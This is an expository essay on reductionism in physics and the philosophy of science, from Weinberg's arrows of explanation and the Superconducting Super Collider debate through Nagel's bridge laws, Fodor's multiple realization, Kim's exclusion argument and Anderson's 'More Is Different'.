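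An arrow of explanation is more than a logical implication. In formal logic, "A implies B" means only that A is never true while B is false, so any two true laws imply each other. Newton and others derived the inverse-square law of gravity from Kepler's laws of planetary motion, yet physicists agree that Newton's laws explain Kepler's. Weinberg supposed that this had something to do with the greater generality of Newton's laws, but found it hard to make that idea precise.

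A short calculation makes the asymmetry easier to see. If a planet moves in a circle of radius r around a star of mass M and takes a time T to go round once, then Newton's laws give

GM/r² = 4π²r/T², and therefore T² = (4π²/GM) r³

where G is the gravitational constant. Kepler's third law states that T² is proportional to r³ for the planets of the Sun. Newton's laws yield the proportionality and also give the constant, which depends on the mass of the central body. They therefore account for a difference that Kepler's law leaves unexplained, namely that the moons of Jupiter obey the same rule with another constant.

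Weinberg called the convergence of the arrows "objective reductionism", because he meant it as a fact about nature rather than about how scientists organise their work. He insisted that it could have been false. The arrows might have led back to several separate sources, as they would if vitalists had been right that living things require changes to the usual rules of physics and chemistry. The arrows might also run in a circle, with no single fundamental level, if some constants of nature have no explanation except that other values would have left no scientists to measure them. Weinberg could not decide which way one arrow pointed, and had changed his mind about it for years. General relativity implies that gravity has a massless particle with a spin of two units, and any such particle must behave as general relativity describes, so either fact might explain the other.

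The evidence for convergence is the record of successful explanations, which is strong between chemistry and quantum mechanics. Weinberg's notion of an arrow is the weaker part of the case because it relies on scientists' shared sense of what explains what, and the claim is only as objective as that sense.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

The talk had a practical purpose. In January 1987 the US administration had decided to build the Superconducting Super Collider, a ring about 53 miles round in which beams of protons would collide, at an estimated cost of 4.4 billion dollars. Congress still had to approve the money, and Weinberg had testified in favour of the project at hearings that spring. He agreed with the project's opponents that money spent on condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, was more certain to bring immediate technological advances, and that particle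 physics was not more intellectually profound. His remaining argument was that particle physics lies closer to the source of the arrows of explanation. He thought this deserved some weight in a funding decision but did not settle it.

Philip Anderson, a leading condensed matter physicist, opposed the collider. In *The Case Against the SSC*, he attacked the idea that science already understands everything between the very small and the very large. He wrote that nobody knew what drove the new high-temperature superconductors or what makes a snowflake, and that high-energy physics would never be of the slightest direct help in finding out. He objected to the collider only because it competed for resources that he thought other fields needed more.

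Both men hardened their language as the dispute went on. According to the historian Joseph D. Martin's *Fundamental Disputations*, Anderson told a congressional task force in 1991 that the laws of complex matter were "simply independent" of those of particle physics. Martin considers this blunter than Anderson's 1972 position, which concerned whether people could derive such laws. In March 1993 Weinberg wrote in the *New York Times* that every principle of meteorology rests on the properties of elementary particles. Pulak Dutta, a physicist at Northwestern University, replied that the discovery of quarks had made no difference to any other area of human activity. Congress cut off the collider's funding later that year. Martin attributes the decision to political and social changes rather than to philosophy, so the cancellation is not evidence for or against reductionism.

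Dutta's reply illustrates why Weinberg separated reductionism as a view of nature from reductionism as a research programme. The philosopher Mary Midgley had asked how the language of physics could convey that George was allowed home from prison at last on Sunday. Weinberg answered in the 1995 essay that he knew of no physicist who was trying to use physics for this. A printout of the motion of every particle in George would not interest anyone who wanted to know whether he was happy to be out. Weinberg valued the reductionist view mainly for ruling out other sorts of explanation, such as a life force. He was more cautious about consciousness. He expected science to explain, at least in principle, everything George does and says, but he doubted that anyone but George would ever know how it feels to be George.

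This separation answers the complaint that reductionism is useless to a meteorologist. It also means that failing to derive a higher-level law in practice does not count against the view. The view therefore depends on the claim that such a law could be derived in principle.

### "In principle" and the iron nucleus

Weinberg raised this problem himself in 1987. Anyone with the right training can deduce Kepler's laws from Newton's. Chemistry is harder, because physicists can solve the Schrödinger equation for a hydrogen molecule but not for DNA. Still, they have an algorithm, the variational principle, which searches for the arrangement of electrons with the lowest energy. With a big enough computer and enough patience, they could calculate anything in chemistry.

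Weinberg thought there was not even an algorithm for atomic nuclei. The relevant theory is quantum chromodynamics (QCD), which describes quarks and the force that binds them. Nobody could use it to calculate the spectrum, or set of energy levels, of the iron nucleus, even with the biggest computer imaginable. Most physicists were still convinced that QCD explains how nuclei behave. They say it does so in principle, Weinberg wrote, "but I am not really sure of what we mean by that".

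Physicists can now do part of what he described. Lattice QCD replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points and calculates directly from the theory. In *Quark-Mass Dependence of Light-Nuclei Masses from Lattice QCD* (2026), Chakraborty, Chavez and colleagues applied it to the lightest nuclei. With realistic quark masses, their result for the deuteron (one proton and one neutron) was consistent with the weakly bound nucleus found in nature, although the uncertainties were large. They also studied helium nuclei, which have three or four protons and neutrons, compared with 56 in the most common iron nucleus. They obtained energies for helium only with artificially heavy quarks, because the data were too noisy at realistic masses.

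Physicists get much further indirectly, by using effective field theory, which takes protons and neutrons as its elements instead of quarks. The symmetries of QCD constrain the form of the forces between these particles, and physicists fit their strengths to experimental data. *Ab Initio Path to Heavy Nuclei* (2013) gives ground-state energies calculated this way for nuclei from oxygen-16 to tin-132, a range that includes iron, and the results qualitatively reproduce the measured trend. In *High-resolution (p,t) reaction measurements as spectroscopic tests of ab-initio theory* (2018), Leach, Holt and colleagues observed 45 energy states in chromium-50 and 67 in zinc-62, which lie on either side of iron, and compared them with such calculations. *Lattice Effective Field Theory Simulations of Nuclei* (2025) describes a technique that yields accurate binding energies for light and medium-mass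 nuclei.

Weinberg's example is therefore partly out of date. Explaining iron in terms of quarks now takes two steps, and physicists can calculate the step from nuclear forces to nuclei much better than the step from quarks to nuclear forces.

His puzzle about what "explains in principle" means remains. If it means that an algorithm exists, then QCD began to explain the deuteron only when someone invented one, which is odd if explanation is a fact of nature. If it means that the facts about quarks fix the facts about nuclei, the claim is only supervenience, which opponents of reductionism also accept. Weinberg's other remarks best fit a third reading, that the higher-level laws follow logically from the lower-level ones, whether or not anyone has a procedure for deriving them. This claim is substantive, but nobody can check it directly without a derivation.

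### Mayr and the middle world

Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, had called Weinberg "an uncompromising reductionist". Weinberg answered in 1987 that he was a compromising one and suspected that they did not really disagree. Mayr replied with "The Limits of Reductionism" in *Nature* in February 1988. According to Weinberg's response in the same issue, Mayr described a "middle world", from the atom to the Solar System, and doubted that discoveries at the new collider would contribute anything to understanding it.

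Weinberg replied by comparing a deeper theory of particles to general relativity, which was of little use to astronomers who calculated the orbits of planets. They could already do so with great precision, and the theory accounted only for one tiny anomaly in Mercury's orbit. It did not help with the major remaining puzzles, such as the long-term stability of the Solar System. But it explained Newton's theories, which had explained so much else. A deeper theory of particles might likewise explain the theories on which chemistry rests, even if it were of no use to an evolutionary biologist. Mayr and Weinberg could both be right, because Mayr was asking whether new particle physics would help anyone account for events in the middle world, while Weinberg was asking whether it would account for the laws behind those events.

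Mayr (2004), in *What makes biology unique?*, makes the case at greater length. He recommends analysis, which means taking a system apart for as long as this yields useful information, and rejects reduction, the claim that the smallest parts provide a complete explanation. A person who wants to understand a hammer gains nothing by examining the molecules of its wooden handle, since a plastic handle would work as well. The connection between the handle and the head makes it a hammer, and that connection does not exist until someone joins them. Similarly, nobody could infer the structure and function of a kidney from a complete catalogue of its molecules.

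These examples count against a reductionist who lists parts and ignores how they fit together. Judging from the diamond example, Weinberg's petty reductionism does take this into account, because it explains the diamond by how its atoms fit together. The lower level also matters more to explaining the hammer than Mayr allows, since the properties of the materials explain why wood and plastic make good handles and wax does not.

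Mayr's point about history is harder for Weinberg to answer. Organisms carry information that their ancestors acquired over a very long time, and Mayr holds that no physical or chemical analysis can recover it. Weinberg can reply that grand reductionism exempts historical accidents. But much of what evolutionary biologists want to explain is historical, so with this exemption grand reductionism explains rather little of their subject.

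The labels added to the confusion. Mayr distinguished "theory reductionism" from "explanatory reductionism". In 1987 Weinberg took theory reductionism to mean that particle physics would absorb the other sciences, and rejected it, although Mayr had told him that it meant the same as objective reductionism. By 1995 Weinberg equated it "more or less" with grand reductionism, and explanatory reductionism with petty reductionism. The second pairing is loose, because Mayr's 2004 definition of explanatory reductionism includes the claim that knowledge of the lowest level is enough to reconstruct all the higher ones, a much stronger claim than Weinberg makes about diamonds.

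### A web instead of a tree

In a review of Weinberg's essay collection *Facing Up*, Anderson (2002) wrote that he agreed with 99 per cent of Weinberg's opinions, but he disagreed about the arrows. He found them comforting, because they give people confidence in scientific explanations, but he thought the structure of science was "more web than tree". In his view, some broad generalisations, such as irreversibility, broken symmetry and adaptive evolution, connect many sciences and need not involve the details of the underlying fields. He therefore rejected Weinberg's statement that biology and economics have no freestanding principles.

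Adaptive evolution is the easiest of the three to test. Bacteria adapt to an antibiotic because they multiply, their offspring vary, and some variants survive better. Programs in a computer simulation can adapt for the same reason. Weinberg could point out that physics underlies every step in both cases. However, the physical details differ, and the combination of copying, variation and selection explains the similarity. An arrow from particle physics explains why each system can copy itself, but not why adaptation follows in any system that copies with variation and selection. That part of the explanation is closer to mathematics. Anderson's objection therefore somewhat weakens the idea of a single source, but not the claim that no biological process requires new forces.

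Abbott has a similar objection, based on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that mathematicians use to study what is computable. People have built one out of patterns in the Game of Life. The theory of computability applies to it, yet nobody could deduce that theory from the rules for live and dead cells. Abbott concludes that the theory's laws are autonomous, contrary to what Weinberg says about the weather. The example establishes that a theory can apply to a system without being a consequence of the system's rules. But the theorems of computability are mathematics and would be true even if no grid of cells existed, whereas a law of weather is a generalisation about how air behaves. Weinberg can therefore accept Abbott's example and still deny that there are independent laws of weather.

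### Testing Abbott's match

Abbott calls static emergence equivalent to petty reductionism because time plays no part in implementing a static property. He is more tentative about dynamic emergence, writing that it "seems to correspond nicely" to grand reductionism. Strictly speaking, a kind of property cannot be equivalent to a doctrine about explanation, so the charitable reading is that petty reductionism explains static properties and grand reductionism explains dynamic ones.

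Gas pressure does not fit the match, because it is a dynamic property with a petty explanation. The explanation is petty because it appeals to constituents, the molecules that push on the container's walls by hitting them and bouncing off. The property is dynamic because pressure is an average over many impacts, and at a given instant there may be no molecule touching a small patch of wall. A defender of the match could reply that pressure can be calculated from a single state if that state includes the molecules' speeds, as in the usual derivation of the gas law. But that calculation still relies on an argument about how often the molecules will reach the wall. This reply is not available for the glider, because its frames contain no speeds. The glider's motion is dynamic, and the behavior of the individual cells explains it completely.

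The diamond example shows that grand reductionism covers static properties too. A diamond's stiffness is static, at least if the model includes the forces between atoms, and its petty explanation is the arrangement of those atoms. Quantum mechanics explains why carbon atoms form four strong bonds, so this further explanation is a step along one of Weinberg's arrows. The variational principle, his own example of an algorithm that links physics to chemistry, compares the energies of possible arrangements of electrons without following any of them through time. The same property can therefore have both a petty explanation and a grand one.

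Einstein's explanation of Newton's theory is grand and involves neither parts nor a simulation. Physicists simplify Einstein's equations for weak gravity and slow motion, and obtain a law that covers all such cases at once. Similarly, one line of algebra gives Kepler's third law for every circular orbit. One could try to treat Einstein's explanation as dynamic emergence, with small regions of space as the elements and his equations as the rules. A simulated planet would then follow almost exactly the orbit that Newton's theory predicts, but physicists do not derive Newton's law this way.

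The remaining case is Abbott's own. He paraphrases Weinberg's claim about the weather as a plan to build a model in which elements such as air, water vapour and radiation interact according to physics. When run, the model will generate phenomena "that we would recognize as cold fronts and thunderstorms". Abbott hopes Weinberg would not object to the paraphrase.

Weinberg claims that theories about fronts are mathematical consequences of theories about air and water, but a simulation produces a front, not a theory. For example, the generalisation that cold fronts usually move faster than warm ones covers a great many possible starting states of the atmosphere, and each run of the model begins from one of them. A thousand runs would be good evidence for the generalisation, as a thousand observed fronts would be, but they would not be a deduction of it.

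A single simulation run is sometimes enough to establish a general result. Running the Game of Life for four steps shows how every undisturbed glider of the same shape and orientation will move, because the rules are the same everywhere on the grid and all such gliders are exactly alike. Simulating one cold front doesn't show how all the others will behave, because no two are exactly alike.

Abbott's phrase "that we would recognize" skips a further step, which is identifying the higher-level phenomenon in the model's output. In 1987 Weinberg imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water and produced a mountain of tape, and asked how anyone would find turbulence or temperature in it. A weather model likewise produces numbers for wind, temperature and humidity, and a meteorologist has to supply the concept of a front to identify one in them.

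A simulation supports the negative half of Weinberg's view. If fronts appear in a model that contains only the physics of air, water and radiation, then no separate law of fronts is needed to produce them. To derive a law about fronts, as grand reductionism requires, a physicist would also need a definition of "front" in terms of the state of the air, and an argument that covers all the relevant starting states. The static/dynamic distinction therefore matches Weinberg's only on the negative half, and only when someone runs a model of many interacting elements to find out whether a familiar pattern will appear without a rule of its own. This is common practice in the study of complex systems and was the case Abbott had in mind. In general, the two distinctions are independent, because static versus dynamic depends on whether a property's definition involves time, while petty versus grand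 depends on whether an explanation appeals to parts or to more general laws.

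## Deriving the laws of one science from another

Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) contains the standard philosophical account of how to deduce a higher-level law, such as one about cold fronts, from a lower-level theory.

Nagel holds that one science reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's theory. Sometimes both use the same terms. Galileo's law of falling bodies and Newton's mechanics, for example, both concern distances, times and accelerations. Reduction is harder when the higher-level law contains a term that the lower-level theory lacks. Mechanics has no term for temperature, and, trivial exceptions aside, a valid deduction cannot introduce a term that its premises lack. Nagel therefore sets two conditions. An additional assumption, which philosophers call a bridge law, must connect the missing term to the lower-level theory (connectability),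 and the higher-level law must follow from the theory together with that assumption (derivability).

In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, Millikan gives an example from cooking. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. A chemist identifies baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. Bicarbonate and hydrogen ions react to form carbon dioxide, so the cooks' rule follows.

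Nagel thought that Laplace's demon could not deduce that a room is warm from the positions and momenta of all particles and the forces between them, because "warm" does not occur in those premises. The demon would also need a bridge law connecting "warm" to the terms that do occur in them. Lacking one is more serious if bridge laws are facts about nature than if they are only definitions, because the demon would then be missing knowledge of the world and not just the meaning of a word.

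### The gas law, step by step

The ideal gas law is PV = NkT, where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the absolute temperature and k Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The derivation starts with N molecules of mass m in a cubic box with sides of length L. The molecules obey Newton's laws, are tiny compared with the gaps between them, exert forces only on impact, and bounce off the walls without losing energy.

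1. A molecule approaches the right-hand wall at speed vₓ and leaves at the same speed in the opposite direction. Its momentum changes by 2mvₓ.
2. It crosses the box and comes back, a distance of 2L, in a time 2L/vₓ. Its average force on the wall is therefore 2mvₓ ÷ (2L/vₓ) = mvₓ²/L.
3. All N molecules together exert a force Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/L, where the brackets mean an average. Dividing by the wall's area, L², gives P = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V.
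4. The molecules move equally in all three dimensions, so ⟨vₓ²⟩ is one third of ⟨v²⟩. Hence PV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩ = ⅔NE, where E = ½m⟨v²⟩ is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule.

The derivation ignores collisions between molecules, a simplification that is more realistic for more dilute gases. Step 4 requires a statistical assumption, because Newton's laws alone would allow every molecule to fly back and forth along the same line. Nagel assumes that each molecule is equally likely to occupy any small range of positions and velocities, within limits set by the total energy.

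The equation PV = ⅔NE still has no temperature term. Substituting the bridge law E = (3/2)kT gives PV = ⅔N × (3/2)kT = NkT, the ideal gas law.

The bridge law also connects a thermometer reading to molecular speeds. At 300 kelvin, or about 27 °C, the mean kinetic energy of a molecule is 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A nitrogen molecule has a mass of about 4.65 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, so its root-mean-square speed, √(3kT/m), is about 517 metres per second, almost one and a half times the speed of sound in nitrogen at that temperature.

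### Identity, definition or discovery

Nagel denies that the bridge law follows from the meanings of its terms. People who say that milk is at 10 °C are not talking about molecules, and some have never heard of them. He argues that whether the law is a convention or a factual hypothesis depends on how a physicist sets out the theory. If nothing else connects molecular energy to measurements, nobody can test the bridge law, and it works as a definition. But the kinetic theory also relates molecular energy to a gas's viscosity and to the flow of heat through it. A physicist can calculate the energy from either of these and check whether it is proportional to the temperature. Otto Stern provided more direct evidence in 1920, when he measured the speed of silver atoms in a beam from a hot wire and found roughly what the theory predicted.

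Nagel argues that even if "temperature" now means mean kinetic energy, deriving the experimental gas law from mechanics still requires a further hypothesis. With that meaning, the sentence that follows from mechanics looks like the gas law but has a different meaning from the law experimenters discovered. Their law is about what thermometers measure, and the further hypothesis connects that quantity with mean kinetic energy.

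Other philosophers think that a bridge law should be an identity, like "water is H₂O". Kuipers (1982), in *The Reduction of Phenomenological to Kinetic Thermostatics*, tests for identity by whether the link can be explained further. If one thing causes another, people can ask how it does so, but if the two are the same thing, there is no gap to explain. He doubts that E = (3/2)kT passes. Physicists could define T and k only because dilute gases already obeyed regular laws, so the equation depends on the laws it is supposed to help derive. The equation also makes the deduction reversible, because PV = NkT and E = (3/2)kT together imply PV = ⅔NE, which would reduce the molecular theory to the gas law.

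Kuipers starts instead from a simpler identity, that two gases are in thermal equilibrium (no heat flows between them on contact) exactly when their molecules have the same mean kinetic energy. Given PV = ⅔NE, all dilute gases in equilibrium with one another then have the same PV/N. Physicists can define T as proportional to PV/N and, by the convention when Kuipers wrote, set T to 273.16 where ice, water and vapour coexist. PV/N then equals kT, and since it also equals ⅔E, E = (3/2)kT.

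The usual bridge law therefore combines a discovery, that gases in equilibrium have equal mean kinetic energies, with a convention, the number 273.16. The equation follows from these and the behaviour of dilute gases. This analysis is persuasive for gases but does not extend to temperature in general, because an oven that contains only radiation has a temperature even though there are no molecules inside it.

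### Laws that are only approximately true

Many higher-level laws are slightly false, so a true theory can't entail them. According to Galileo's law, a falling body's acceleration near the ground is constant, but according to Newton's, it increases as the body approaches the Earth's centre, by about 0.003 per cent over a fall of 100 metres. The two laws are inconsistent, even though philosophers often cite the derivation of Galileo's law from Newton's as a model reduction.

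As a remedy, Kenneth Schaffner proposed in 1967 that the lower-level theory needs to entail only a corrected version of the higher-level one (*Intertheory Relations in Physics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The corrected version must closely resemble the original, make better predictions, and explain both why the original failed and why it worked as well as it did. *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann, 2010) defends a revised form of this account, in which a scientist adds special assumptions to the lower-level theory to obtain a restricted version of it, and then applies bridge laws to reach the corrected higher-level theory.

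Gases fit this pattern well. If molecules take up space and attract one another, the kinetic theory gives van der Waals' law:

(P + aN²/V²)(V − bN) = NkT

Here b allows for the size of the molecules and a for their attraction. When the gas is very dilute, both corrections become negligible and the equation becomes the ideal gas law. The same derivation explains why the simpler law works in dilute gases and fails near the point where a gas turns to liquid. Schaffner's account gives no general measure of how close a resemblance has to be.

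Nagel thought that deducing a single law would be a minor achievement, because a physicist could have chosen the bridge law to make the deduction work. He was more impressed that kinetic theory connected laws that had seemed independent. Physicists can calculate Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of gas, from heat measurements, the jittering of small particles in water, or the structure of crystals, and the results agree.

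Nagel also insisted that a claim of reducibility must specify a date. Thermodynamics reduces to modern statistical mechanics but not to the mechanics of 1700. This was his answer to Broad, who argued in 1925 that nobody could deduce the behaviour of a compound like water, even in principle. Nagel wrote that the atomic theories of about 1910 did not permit the deduction, but that researchers were making slow progress on it with quantum mechanics. Anyone who argues that no theory of the parts will ever suffice must also rule out theories that nobody has invented yet.

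### Money and multiple realization

The most influential objection to Nagel comes from Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*. His example is Gresham's law, which is usually put as "bad money drives out good". If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people spend the poorer coin and hoard the better one. Suppose an economic law has the form "S₁ events bring about S₂ events". The strict version of reduction that Fodor attacks requires two bridge laws and a law of physics:

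S₁ ↔ P₁,  S₂ ↔ P₂,  P₁ → P₂

P₁ would have to be a physical description that fits every monetary exchange and nothing else. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum, others dollar bills, and others signing a cheque. Philosophers call it multiple realization when many different physical arrangements can implement the same higher-level property. Fodor concedes that an immortal physicist could list every exchange that ever happened. The list would not be a law of nature, though, because a law would also have to cover exchanges that could have happened but didn't.

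Fodor accepts that every individual exchange of money is a physical event, a view he calls token physicalism. He rejects the stronger view, type physicalism, that every kind of event in economics or psychology matches a kind in physics. He thinks special sciences exist because the world contains regularities among events of different physical kinds, and that they would exist even if particles were large enough to watch.

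A reductionist could try to save the reduction by writing S₁ ↔ (P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ). Fodor allows such statements but denies that they are laws. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but he sees no law that "sunlight on green plants or friction" produces "carbohydrates or heat". His account also explains why economic and psychological laws have exceptions. If one of the physical realizations of S₁ does not lead to any realization of S₂, the law that S₁ leads to S₂ fails in that case, while the laws of physics hold without exception.

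Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 with the example of jade. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Someone who tests a thousand pieces of jade, all of which happen to be jadeite, has learned nothing about nephrite, so "jade" is a poor term for a scientific law. Kim argued that if pain is as varied physically as Fodor supposes, "pain" is a poor term too, and human pain and octopus pain need separate sciences, each of which could reduce to the biology of its own species. Millikan similarly concludes that human, ape, Martian and robot psychology would have to be different sciences. On Kim's view, a kind with many realizers is either reducible case by case or not a proper scientific kind.

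Fodor answered in 1997 that pain is unlike jade, because laws about pain may hold across its different realizations, and only research can settle whether they do. He admitted that he could not explain why such different materials should produce the same regularities. Loewer (2009) recounts in *Why is there anything except physics?* that this defence led Fodor to ask the question in the title.

The gas law shows that multiple realization does not always prevent a derivation. Helium, nitrogen and argon have different molecules, but a molecule's mass and speed affect the result only through its kinetic energy, so one proof covers all three gases. A defender of reduction therefore needs to find what the realizers have in common and state it in lower-level terms. In the case of money, wampum and cheques share mainly the fact that people expect others to accept them. Stating this in terms of physics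 looks hopeless, but stating it in terms of psychology, one level below economics, is more promising.

A higher-level law can be proved case by case even if the cases have no common feature. If physics entails the law for wampum, for notes and for cheques, then it entails the law for anything on that list. Fodor accepts this inference. The proof would not explain why the cases agree, and it would not cover a currency that someone invents next year. Fodor's argument is therefore strong against a unified derivation but much weaker against deducibility in principle. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, distinguishes the claim that physics can explain every higher-level law from the claim that it can explain every individual event that other sciences explain, and criticises the argument's use against both.

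Gillett (2025), in *Reduction, Emergence and the Metaphysics in Science*, reports a consensus among philosophers that Nagelian reduction is absent from sciences such as biology, partly because biologists offer few laws, mostly produce models rather than theories, and give many explanations that are not deductions. But biologists routinely explain wholes by their parts, as when they explain a muscle's contraction by filaments that slide past one another. Explanation by parts can therefore work in biology even though Nagel's model fails there, and Weinberg, for one, never rested his case on that model.

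### The exclusion argument

Kim also argued that higher-level causes, such as the thirst of a person who reaches for a glass, produce nothing beyond what lower-level causes already produce. His argument uses five premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists along with the positions that result from rejecting each one.

| Premise | In the example | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The person's neural state guarantees that she is thirsty. | Dualists about substances, and some strong emergentists |
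| Reality | Her thirst exists. | Eliminativists |
| Efficacy | Her thirst causes her to reach. | Epiphenomenalists |
| Distinctness | Her thirst is not the same thing as her neural state. | Reductionists, including Kim |
| Closure | Her arm's movement has a sufficient physical cause. | Most strong emergentists |

Closure implies that the neural state, together with other physical conditions, is enough to move the arm. Efficacy implies that the thirst moves it too, and distinctness implies that the thirst and the neural state are two causes. The movement then has two separate sufficient causes, as when two people throw stones that hit a window at the same instant. Such coincidences happen, but Kim found it incredible that one should occur every time a thirsty person drinks.

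The problem remains even if mental states cause only other mental states. Suppose thirst causes a decision to drink. The decision depends on a neural state of its own, and that state has a sufficient physical cause, which is therefore enough to bring about the decision too. Thirst could add something only by affecting the neurons. Philosophers call the influence of a whole or a higher-level state on lower-level parts downward causation. The same reasoning applies outside the mind, for example to a hurricane that uproots a tree.

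One reply is that causation relates particular events. If this episode of thirst is this neural event, as token physicalism implies, there is only one cause and nothing to exclude. Thirst in general can still differ from any one type of neural state. A critic will ask whether the event moves the arm because it is thirst or because of its neural properties, so the same question arises about properties instead of events.

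Interventionists answer by redefining "cause." On the philosopher James Woodward's account, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. If we give the woman a drink, she will no longer reach for the glass, but if we alter a few of her neurons and leave her thirsty, she will still reach for it. Her thirst therefore makes a difference to whether she reaches, while much of the detail in her exact neural state does not. Carl Craver uses an account of this kind to defend higher-level causes in neuroscience.

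Michael Baumgartner objected that a proper intervention must hold the other causes of an effect fixed, and nobody can change a person's thirst while holding her whole neural state fixed. Woodward replied that this requirement makes sense only for causes that can vary independently, which thirst and its neural basis cannot do.

In the Game of Life, a glider can hit a two-by-two square and destroy it. Removing the glider beforehand saves the square, so the glider is a cause in the interventionist sense. Yet the rules for single cells determine every step of the collision, and the glider adds nothing to them. Interventionists are right that higher-level causal claims can be true and useful, but these claims provide no evidence of additional forces or powers, as Kim argues.

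### New powers in organised wholes

Strong emergentists usually reject closure, since the new powers they attribute to some organised wholes would affect what the parts do. This view is compatible with the form of physical theory. Schrödinger's equation, for example, doesn't specify which forces exist. Physicists have to supply them, and they could include a force that appears only in certain complex systems. Physicists have added new interactions before, such as the weak nuclear force, when the known ones could not explain the data.

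The main objection is the lack of evidence. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin wrote in 1992 that there was "not a scintilla" of it. Proposed examples usually turn out to have a lower-level explanation. David Yates, for instance, argues that the bent shape of a water molecule gives it a new causal power. The shape leaves one side slightly positive and the other slightly negative, so the molecule turns in an electric field. Carbon dioxide also has charged atoms, but they lie in a straight line and their effects cancel. The shape clearly matters, but it consists of distances and angles between atoms, which a lower-level description already includes, and the forces on the separate atoms account for the turning.

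A second difficulty is that a new power of the whole may turn out to be an unfamiliar power of the parts. In a modified Game of Life, for example, a dead cell with only two live neighbours might come to life whenever it lies next to a complete glider. An observer could call this a power of gliders, but a programmer could produce the same behaviour with a longer rule for single cells that takes account of a larger neighbourhood. Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong accept something close to this, supposing that particles have dispositions that stay hidden until the particles form the right structure. Strong emergentists can add that the glider rule would be simpler and more unified than the cell rule. That is a good reason to prefer it as an explanation, but a weaker reason to believe that wholes have powers their parts lack.

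Gillett describes a recent version of strong emergence, held by some scientists, whose slogan is that parts behave differently in wholes. Its supporters cite electrons in superconductors and proteins in cells, whose behaviour researchers cannot fully explain from what they know of simpler systems. These gaps are compatible with strong emergence but don't establish it, because the behaviour could also follow from known laws in a way nobody has yet worked out.

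### Consciousness

Consciousness is the main disputed case, because the objection to reducing it would remain even if science fully explained behaviour. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees a red object, she seems to learn what red looks like. If so, facts about experience do not follow from the physical facts. Many physicalists reply that Mary gains a new ability, or a new way of thinking about a brain state she already knew about, rather than a new fact.

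Bridge laws make the disagreement more exact. Suppose neuroscientists found that a certain neural state always accompanies the experience of red. Nagel would have been satisfied with this law. He wrote that explaining headaches would mean stating the physical conditions in which they occur, as a matter of contingent fact, and would not show headaches to be illusory. But by Kuipers' test, one could still ask why that neural state feels like anything at all. The corresponding question about gases disappears once someone understands what thermal equilibrium is. Chalmers and other anti-physicalists think the question about experience will never disappear, while physicalists expect it to, or regard it as a product of how people think about their own minds.

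Weinberg's position lies between these. He thought science could explain all of George's behaviour, but that only George will know how it feels to be George. In his New York Review of Books essay, he expected consciousness to appear in that explanation as one of its higher-level concepts. He thought consciousness was hard to study by ordinary scientific methods because people know it directly rather than through the senses.

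Weinberg's doubt is about what outsiders can know, and does not imply that George's feelings are anything beyond his brain. George may know a brain state by having it, and an outsider by measuring it. If the feeling is something extra and physics explains all of George's behaviour, then the feeling plays no part in what he does. Kim had some sympathy for this epiphenomenalist view of the qualities of experience. Awkwardly, it implies that George's pain has nothing to do with why he says he is in pain.

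Strong emergentists avoid that consequence by claiming that conscious states influence neurons, which makes their view testable. Some neurons would have to fire, or fail to fire, contrary to predictions based on their chemistry and electrical inputs. Nobody has found such a neuron, but nobody can yet calculate a living brain's activity from physics precisely enough to rule one out.

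## Large numbers, broken symmetry and phase transitions

Even if a whole has no powers beyond those of its parts, it may be impossible to derive the whole's behaviour from the laws for its parts. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that the same fundamental laws control all ordinary matter, including minds and bodies, but rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who knows those laws could reconstruct the universe from them.

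Anderson ordered the sciences so that the objects of one obey the laws of another. The objects of chemistry obey the laws of many-body physics (the physics of large collections of particles), and those of molecular biology obey the laws of chemistry. But he denied that chemistry is just applied physics or that psychology is just applied biology. He thought that scientists need new concepts and generalisations at each stage, and that finding them takes as much creativity as particle physics does. The obstacles are scale and complexity, while the underlying laws stay the same. Electrodynamics and quantum theory cover nearly everything he discusses, so his claim doesn't involve strong emergence.

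### From ammonia to sugar

Anderson's first example is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen is slightly negative and the hydrogens are slightly positive, so the molecule should have an electric dipole moment, a separation of charge along the pyramid's axis. Anderson found this strange as a graduate student because one of his professors was proving that no nucleus has a dipole moment, and the proof relied on symmetries that should hold in general.

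The proof applies only to stationary states, which do not change with time. The laws treat a pyramid and its mirror image alike. The nitrogen atom can tunnel through the triangle of hydrogen atoms and turn the pyramid inside out, so a molecule that starts in one form does not stay in it. A stationary state must combine both forms equally, so their dipole moments cancel.

Anderson then considered heavier molecules. Ammonia inverts about 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second, and he put the rate for hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, at a tenth of that. Spectroscopists have since looked for this inversion without finding it, so the true rate is probably far lower. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride inverting, although in theory it should eventually. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never invert at ordinary temperatures. Tunnelling becomes exponentially less likely as the moving atoms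 get heavier and the barrier between the two forms gets higher or wider.

No new law appears in this sequence. The equations are symmetric between left-handed and right-handed sugar, as they are between the two forms of ammonia, but a sugar molecule keeps its handedness for longer than anyone could wait. Whether it makes sense to attribute one fixed shape to a molecule depends on how quickly the shape changes compared with the process under study, even though shape seems like a clear case of a static property.

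The symmetry also holds in large populations of free molecules. Synthesising sugar near thermal equilibrium produces equal numbers of both forms on average. Living organisms make only one form, and Anderson remarks that it took living matter to produce this imbalance.

### Broken symmetry

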